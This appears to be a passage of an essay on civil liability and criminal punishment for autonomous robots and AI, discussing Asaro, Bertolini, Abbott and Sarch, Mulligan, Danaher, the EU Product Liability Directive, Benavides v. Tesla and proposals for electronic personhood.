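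A gap in responsibility opens when a maker couldn't foresee its robot's act and the robot can't be held responsible. Asaro says that the law could cope with unpredictability if whoever introduced it could be held liable, or if someone could manage the risk. If a robot acted on its own but predictably, its maker would be responsible for harm the maker should have foreseen. On the Stanford CIS website, Calo similarly warns of "a victim with no perpetrator."

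One could reply that the company introduced the unpredictability when it chose to sell a robot that keeps learning. Asaro's own concession seems to allow a court to make that company pay. Asaro answers that justice requires those who will be liable to understand the risk they are taking on and to have some means of controlling it. That is a reasonable demand, but it concerns whether holding the company liable would be fair, and does not show that the law has nobody to hold liable.

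Asaro then considers what a government could do. Under a precautionary approach, it would prohibit autonomous machines and lose the benefits of the good ones. Under a permissive approach, it would allow them and let society absorb the costs. Many useful machines would appear, along with harmful ones, and some victims would get no compensation. Asaro expects a public backlash to follow. He attributes the permissive approach to Samir Chopra and Laurence White, although Chopra told Communications of the ACM that he expected the law to make a robot's owner or operator responsible for its accidents.

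The third approach is strict liability. Asaro fears it would stifle innovation, because only large companies in profitable markets could accept such a big, uncertain risk. He says it might work for self-driving cars, medical-care robots and financial trading algorithms. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funded his research for the paper, reported that Volvo planned to take full responsibility for accidental harm by its self-driving cars, and pointed out that strict liability gives makers a reason to build safer machines. Volvo's plan fits what Asaro says about large companies, but it doesn't help a small firm with a useful robot and thin profits.

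Asaro would prefer to rethink agency, causation and responsibility altogether, but he admits that "it is not yet clear how this might work." He presents the paper, which frames the problem, as the first step in a larger project.

### Did Asaro change his mind?

Asaro had sounded much calmer in 2013. He told Communications of the ACM that product liability mostly applied to robots as it always had, although he added that companies were nervous about the uncertainty.

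Asaro changed his mind between 2013 and 2016, but less than the two statements suggest. In 2013 he was talking about the robots of the day, and in 2016 he still thought that engineers could test most of what machines had learned. The inadequacy he described in 2016 mainly concerned machines that keep learning after release, which were rare in 2013. But he had become less confident that courts could settle the hard cases one at a time, as he had expected in 2013, and now thought the concepts themselves needed work.

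### Are robots just products?

In *Robots as Products* (2013), the Italian legal scholar Andrea Bertolini had already argued that robots are products. He was replying to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who held that learning machines create a "responsibility gap" because their programmers lose control of them. Bertolini's argument also works against Asaro.

Bertolini distinguishes between what is unpredictable and what is unforeseeable. A maker can't predict what its delivery robot will do on a given afternoon, but it can easily foresee that a robot on a pavement will sometimes run into somebody. For Bertolini, a risk is unforeseeable only if nobody could have recognized it with the knowledge available, or if it arises from an extremely remote use. Matthias imagined an elevator that learns a building's traffic patterns and leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, making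 him miss a meeting. Bertolini replies that the maker should have expected unusual days, such as when a conference fills one floor, and should have included a way to override the program.

A robot's ability to learn doesn't change this, because the maker decides whether to allow it. A company can finish training its robot before selling it, as a trainer does with a guide dog. It should let the robot keep learning after the sale only if it can build in adequate safeguards.

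Bertolini also denies that liability requires control, arguing that the law often makes people pay for harm they could not have stopped at the time. Because employers profit from their employees' work, they are liable for harm the employees cause, even though employees are far more autonomous than any robot. Italy's highest court held in 1976 that a parent could be liable for a child's act even though he was on holiday elsewhere when it happened.

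Asaro considers some exceptions to ordinary product liability. For driverless cars, he suggests that owners might carry compulsory insurance, pay the victim first, and then perhaps sue the maker. He would also consider more lenient liability rules for makers of robotic limbs, who have few customers and can't anticipate everything people will do with a robotic hand. His reasons are the size of the market and the value of the product, and have little to do with the robots' autonomy or ability to learn.

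Rachum-Twaig takes the opposite view. He argues that people use AI to get behavior that nobody specified in advance. If courts call every resulting harm foreseeable, foreseeability will no longer limit liability, and makers will pay for harm they could not have prevented. If courts don't, product liability will not cover some victims. He would therefore require companies to monitor their robots for abnormal behavior, build in an emergency stop, and keep supporting and patching the robots after sale. Courts would presume negligence if a company neglected these duties. If it had met them, product liability would not apply, and the pedestrian would have to prove actual negligence, perhaps using the monitoring records.

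Bertolini has the better argument about the broken leg. Rachum-Twaig himself accepts that if a self-driving car runs a red light for reasons no one can explain, the injury is still a foreseeable kind of harm. The same is true of a collision with a delivery robot. Rachum-Twaig's conclusion also depends partly on his definition of "AI", which covers only programs that make a robot act in ways people can't explain or foresee.

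Asaro's case is stronger when the harm isn't physical. He imagines an automated personal assistant that decides to pass its user's medical details to a third party without asking her. American product liability generally covers injury and property damage, so she would struggle to use it even if everyone had foreseen the problem. Product liability may also not cover a robot that a company provides as a service instead of selling. Bertolini's approach also has a practical weakness. The victim usually has to prove that a safer design was possible, which could be very expensive when nobody fully understands the system.

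### The law in 2026

The European Union has now largely adopted Bertolini's answer for physical injuries. Its revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive counts software as a product. Courts must consider any ability a product has to keep learning after sale when deciding whether it is defective. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm this causes.

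Suppose the pedestrian lives in Lisbon and the restaurant bought a robot that went on sale in 2027. The maker can't avoid liability by showing that the robot learned the harmful behavior later, if the software was still under the maker's control. If the technology is so complex that the pedestrian would have excessive difficulty proving a defect, and she shows that one is likely, the court must presume the defect. The maker can still argue that scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, unless her country has removed that defense. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or invasions of privacy, so it doesn't resolve the case of Rachum-Twaig's assistant.

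It also does little about the restaurant's liability, since it is aimed mainly at manufacturers and others in the supply chain. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault, including claims against people who use AI systems. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A claim that the restaurant was careless therefore depends on each country's law.

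One US test of this question is *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019, a Tesla driver in Key Largo, Florida, bent down to look for his dropped phone while the Autopilot driver-assistance system was on. The car drove through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed the driver, who was overriding the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami found him 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at about $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which said it would appeal.

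The jury reached this result with the old concepts of defective design and failure to warn, which supports what Asaro said in 2013. The case is a weaker test of his 2016 argument, because a human driver was supposed to be watching the road and Autopilot's unpredictability was not the main issue. The compensation Tesla owed also depended heavily on the rule on shared fault. Florida has abolished joint and several liability in most such cases, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. Under the older rule, the plaintiffs could have sought the whole $129 million from Tesla, less any credit for what the driver had paid them. The EU directive, by contrast, does not let a manufacturer reduce what it owes a victim because a third party also contributed to the harm.

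Software agents that buy and sell for people raise the question of principal and agent again. Asaro mentions shopping bots that bought illegal goods online as part of an art project. Chinen says that lawyers mostly use agency law to analyze a program that makes a contract its owner never authorized. Bertolini cites a 1957 case in which a New Jersey court held that a business whose carelessness lets an impostor pose as its salesman can't escape liability by saying that the impostor had no authority. By the same reasoning, a shop might have to honor a refund that its chatbot wrongly promised, and the customer wouldn't need to show that the chatbot was a legal agent in Asaro's sense. But the rule protects people who relied on what the supposed agent told them, and the pedestrian didn't rely on the robot.

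## Whether a robot can be a legal person or be punished

The pedestrian with the broken leg has, in the claims discussed so far, sued only people and companies. In his 2012 chapter, "A Body to Kick, but Still No Soul to Damn," Asaro also considers whether a court could act against the robot itself.

His title adapts a saying attributed to Edward Thurlow, an eighteenth-century lord chancellor of England, that no one can expect a corporation to have a conscience when it has no soul to be damned and no body to be kicked. The legal scholar John Coffee used the saying in the title of a 1981 article on punishing corporations, and Asaro draws on that article. Fortune (2015) also quotes the saying in an article about how to discipline a machine that commits a crime.

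A delivery robot does have a body, and the injured pedestrian could kick it. But as far as anyone knows, it would feel no pain or guilt and wouldn't understand why she was kicking it.

### Guilt and the purposes of punishment

Criminal guilt is usually harder to prove than civil liability. Most crimes require a voluntary act, which excludes reflexes and convulsions. They also require a guilty state of mind, such as intending the harm or knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk of it. The defendant must also be capable of guilt, which is why small children and some people with severe mental illness have a defense.

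Suppose a driver hits someone while texting, and a judge sends her to prison. The sentence might serve several purposes. Retribution means giving her what she deserves, in proportion to her blame. Deterrence means using fear of punishment to discourage her, and other drivers who hear about the case, from committing crimes. Reform means changing her so that she drives responsibly after her release.

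Asaro compares robots to domesticated animals, which act on their own to some extent although people don't hold them morally responsible. Robots "have bodies to kick," he writes in a passage quoted in Mulligan's *Revenge against Robots* (2018), but it isn't clear that kicking them as punishment would bring about retribution, reform or deterrence.

Asaro argues that criminal guilt requires a moral agent with a guilty mind, and that present robots aren't moral agents. Retribution therefore fails, because a robot that can't be guilty doesn't deserve punishment. Deterrence also fails, he argues, because it works only on agents who can see that a choice they are considering resembles one for which somebody else was punished. If a court had one delivery robot crushed, a second wouldn't decide to slow down as a result.

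It is less clear whether reform applies to robots, because an engineer can change how a robot behaves by rewriting or retraining its software. But this is a repair that doesn't need a trial, and she would do the same after an accident that was nobody's fault.

The premise about deterrence may be too strong for future machines. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, accept that present systems don't respond to punishment but think an engineer could build one that did, for example by programming it to adapt after a conviction. They add that programming the machine to obey the law in the first place might work better. That seems right, so deterring such a machine would be possible but rather pointless.

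Asaro's three goals of punishment also leave out incapacitation, which means preventing an offender from doing further harm, usually by imprisonment. This is the one purpose of punishment that works well on a robot, since someone can switch it off. But a regulator can order a recall without a conviction.

None of this means that robots could never be guilty. According to Abbott and Sarch, Asaro's chapter proposes a kind of Turing test for deciding whether an artificial agent is fit to stand trial. This is a little surprising because Asaro criticized the "moral Turing Test" in 2006, although fitness for trial is a narrower matter than general moral competence.

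### Which copy is the offender?

In 2016 Asaro added a problem that doesn't arise with human defendants. If a program commits an offense, the offender might be the copy that was running at the time or, as copyright law might suggest, all the copies together.

Suppose the maker has sold 5,000 delivery robots with identical software, and one of them breaks the pedestrian's leg. If a court destroys that robot, 4,999 others will behave the same way. If it destroys them all, thousands of restaurants lose robots that never hurt anyone. The owner might also have a backup of the destroyed robot, and could load it into a new body the next morning.

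The answer depends on what the court wants to achieve. Correcting every copy that shares the fault makes sense for safety, but retribution applies only to the robot that committed the act, not to identical copies. The robots also learn, so after a year on different streets the 5,000 robots may no longer be identical, and the fault may exist in only one of them.

A legislature could register each robot under a serial number, much as governments register companies, and define the defendant by law as whatever software was running in that robot's body. Courts would then know whom to charge, but not whether a robot with completely new software should be held responsible for what the old software did.

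Asaro nevertheless calls treating artificial agents as legal persons "likely to be the easier problem" compared with near-term liability. By "artificial agents" he means machines that might one day qualify as legal and moral agents, to which existing liability law could partly apply.

### The comparison with corporations

An obvious reply to Asaro is that courts already convict corporations, which on most views have no minds of their own, so they might convict robots too. Asaro took the comparison seriously in 2012, but wrote that much more work was needed to judge how fruitful it was. By 2016 he had concluded that treating robots as fictitious persons, like corporations, "does not really solve the problem."

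In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) take up the work Asaro had called for and reject the comparison between robots and corporations as a guide to moral responsibility. Their main reason is that a corporation consists of people and can act only through them, while neither is true of a robot. They imagine a program that approves mortgages in a racist pattern because a racist wrote it. The program would go on as before even if the programmer later gave up his racism, whereas if every member of a racist organization reformed, they would start to remove its racist policies.

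Fining a company can deter wrongdoing because it gives the shareholders a reason to watch the managers more closely. Bhargava and Velasquez object that such collective punishment is unjust, but they accept that it can work. A robot has no shareholders or managers who could respond to punishment. Bhargava and Velasquez say that using a computer virus to punish a self-driving car would be like shooting arrows at the sky because of a tornado.

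They go too far when they say that punishing a machine can't hurt innocent people because machines aren't made of people. A robot usually has an owner. If a court destroys a restaurant's $5,000 robot, the restaurant loses $5,000, just as shareholders lose money when a court fines their company. So punishing a robot could influence people, but only by taking something from them. A court could do that more directly by fining the restaurant, if the restaurant deserved it.

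Their argument mostly supports Asaro. They also concede that a legislature can treat almost anything as if it were responsible, and mention that courts have attributed crimes to pigs, rats and snails. The precedent of the corporation therefore shows that lawmakers could make a robot a legal person, but not that the robot would be guilty of anything.

### A case for punishing machines

Abbott and Sarch make the most careful case for punishing AI, although they decide against it. They focus on what they call Hard AI Crimes, in which a machine does something that would be criminal if a person did it, but no identifiable person is criminally to blame.

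They start with an art project that Asaro mentioned in 2016, a program called Random Darknet Shopper. It received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend in an online market, and bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, and later returned everything except the Ecstasy. That case was fairly easy because humans had sent the program to an illegal market. In a harder, hypothetical case, a program that buys class materials for Harvard students learns from their online discussions to order radioactive material, and students die, even though the program's developers and the university had taken reasonable care.

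Abbott and Sarch think punishing the program could still deter people. Developers and owners would try to avoid building or using dangerous systems because the punishment would deprive them of a valuable one. A conviction would also publicly condemn what happened to the victims.

To deal with the missing guilty mind, they consider three legal devices:

- A court could attribute a human's state of mind to the machine, as courts do when they convict a company because of what its employee intended. This fails in exactly the hard cases, where no human had a guilty mind.
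- A legislature could create crimes for machines that require no guilty mind. It would still have to deal with the requirement of a voluntary act, perhaps by giving machines a duty to avoid certain harms and punishing them for failing in it.
- Courts could define machine versions of mental states by looking at behavior. A car would intend to hit a pedestrian if it monitored its surroundings for ways to make a collision more likely and adjusted its driving accordingly.

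The last idea is the most interesting because it answers Asaro's demand for a guilty mind without claiming that machines are conscious. By that standard, the delivery robot probably didn't intend harm, since it didn't steer towards the pedestrian. Recklessness fits better. Suppose the robot calculated a 5% chance of hitting her and kept going to save ten seconds. That looks reckless, but somebody at the company may have chosen how much risk the robot would accept. If so, the robot's choice resulted from a human one, as with the hospital's rule for rationing drugs, and the recklessness is largely that person's. The case for blaming a person would be weaker if the robot had learned to accept the risk by itself.

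Asaro also has a good answer to the argument from deterrence. The argument relies on frightening owners and developers, so it doesn't show that a robot can be deterred. In a Hard AI Crime, these people have already taken reasonable care. Penalizing them anyway is strict liability in another form, and raises his earlier worry about people bearing a risk they can neither understand nor control.

Abbott and Sarch themselves think the drawbacks of punishing machines are too great. It would require large changes to criminal law, might encourage people to treat machines as human, and could lead to "rights creep," in which machines that start with only duties gradually gain rights. They prefer new crimes for people who carelessly design, test or operate AI, perhaps with a designated "Responsible Person" for each system. For a commercial product, this person would be the manufacturer by default.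 The Responsible Person could face criminal penalties for neglecting duties of supervision, or might be liable only for compensation. They also suggest a compensation fund, modeled on the US fund financed by a tax on vaccines.

Their proposal stays close to Asaro's approach because it keeps the duties on humans, but it doesn't entirely close the gap. If the Responsible Person supervised the Harvard program properly and it still killed students, there would again be nobody to convict unless the law punished her without fault. Abbott and Sarch have serious reservations about that, and in 2019 they knew of no high-profile Hard AI Crimes that would justify it.

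### What victims want

Mulligan accepts much of what Asaro says about retribution, reform and deterrence, but argues that punishing a robot can serve another purpose, satisfying its victims. She imagines a gardening robot that learns from unusual experiences to break windows instead of pruning bushes. Nobody can explain why, and no other robot of the same model does it. She thinks the best answer to who caused the damage is then "the robot," so a victim isn't mistaken to be angry with it.

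Money may not be enough for such a victim. Mulligan points out that many people who sue say they want an apology, and that courts sometimes award a token sum just to recognize a wrong. She therefore suggests holding formal, public proceedings against robots if such proceedings prove to help people recover.

Her argument depends heavily on that condition. One study she cites, about revenge on other people, found that it satisfies them when the wrongdoer understands that they are suffering because of what they did. A robot may be unable to show this understanding in a way people would appreciate, though she hopes an official judgment could make up for that. Another study, also about revenge on people, found that it can prolong distress by keeping the offense on the avenger's mind.

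Asaro can accept that publicly smashing a robot might comfort someone without accepting that it punishes the robot. He also has reason to be wary of the practice, since he warned in 2006 against treating robots as moral agents too early, and a company could easily use it to look as if it had answered for an injury. An injured pedestrian might get more satisfaction from hearing an executive explain under oath why the brakes failed.

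In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher starts from the same human wish but doesn't recommend acting on it. He argues that people are natural retributivists, who look for a culpable wrongdoer when somebody gets hurt. As robots do more, they will cause more harm. People will want to blame the robots, or else their makers and programmers, but often none of them will deserve it. He calls this a retribution gap.

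Compensation can't fill this gap. Danaher thinks that strict liability, vicarious liability or an insurance fund could pay victims even when nobody was to blame, but none of these provides a person who deserves to suffer. Asaro's liability problem is largely about compensation, so a government could solve most of it and still face a public that wanted somebody punished.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Danaher cites evidence that people readily see agency where there is none, and that they will punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off. But people also learn to accept that some harm is an accident, as they do when a branch falls on a car. And the gap exists only if no human was seriously at fault. If managers knew about the bad brakes, the public can fairly blame them.

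Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2021) tested attitudes like these in two studies with 3,559 people, who judged scenarios in which AI programs and robots caused harm. People wanted to punish the machines, even though they didn't think the machines had mental states. But they didn't want machines to own assets or have physical independence, and without these a machine can't pay damages or be deprived of liberty. People also thought that punishment might reform a machine but wouldn't work as a deterrent.

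The respondents therefore shared the desire Danaher describes and much of Asaro's doubt about whether punishment would work. This is some evidence for a retribution gap, but much weaker evidence for Mulligan's proposal, because the respondents hadn't been hurt by the machine in the story, and nobody measured whether punishing it would make a real victim feel better.

### Electronic persons

A legal person that exists to pay compensation needs only money and a rule that lets people sue it, so a robot could be one without having a mind. If every delivery robot had to have its own insured fund of $250,000, a pedestrian owed $100,000 in compensation could sue the robot and collect the money from its fund.

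The European Parliament raised a similar idea in 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons," responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. Abbott and Sarch report that more than 150 experts objected in an open letter that legal personality for robots was inappropriate under any legal model. In October 2020 the Parliament declared that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

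Joanna Bryson and other critics argued that electronic persons could shield humans from liability they deserved. If the pedestrian could sue only the robot and its fund held only $20,000, she would lose $80,000 while the restaurant and the maker paid nothing more. A legislature could prevent this by requiring a large enough fund or by keeping the humans liable as well. But then it could just require the restaurant to carry insurance, so making the robot a legal person would add very little.

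For Asaro, the corporate fiction "does not really solve the problem," probably because a corporation can pay only with money that people put into it, and somebody would have to fund a robot in the same way. The fiction changes who is named in the lawsuit, but it doesn't settle the hard questions of who should fund the robot and how much risk they should bear.

Personhood might also be possible without a special law. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that existing American statutes allow software to direct a limited liability company that has no human members. Because such a company could own property and pay damages, it would get around Asaro's objection that artificial agents aren't legal persons, but it wouldn't give the software a guilty mind.

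*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Joel Leibo and colleagues, defends a more flexible version. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can confer piece by piece. A legislature could let a software agent make contracts and face sanctions for breaking them, without deciding whether it is conscious. This answers Asaro's objection about legal status, and digital identities could help with the problem of copies by establishing which agent made a contract. The proposal doesn't explain how a sanction could give a machine what it deserves.

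*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes that courts examine how an AI system pursues goals, predicts outcomes and guards against harm, and use the findings to divide blame among the people who developed, deployed and used it. Courts would not treat the system as a legal person or a defendant, so they would not have to punish it or decide which copy is guilty. The proposal is closest to Asaro's view of robots as parts of socio-technical systems. It could help a prosecutor find the manager who ignored the faulty brakes, but in the Harvard case everyone took reasonable care, so there would be no one to convict.
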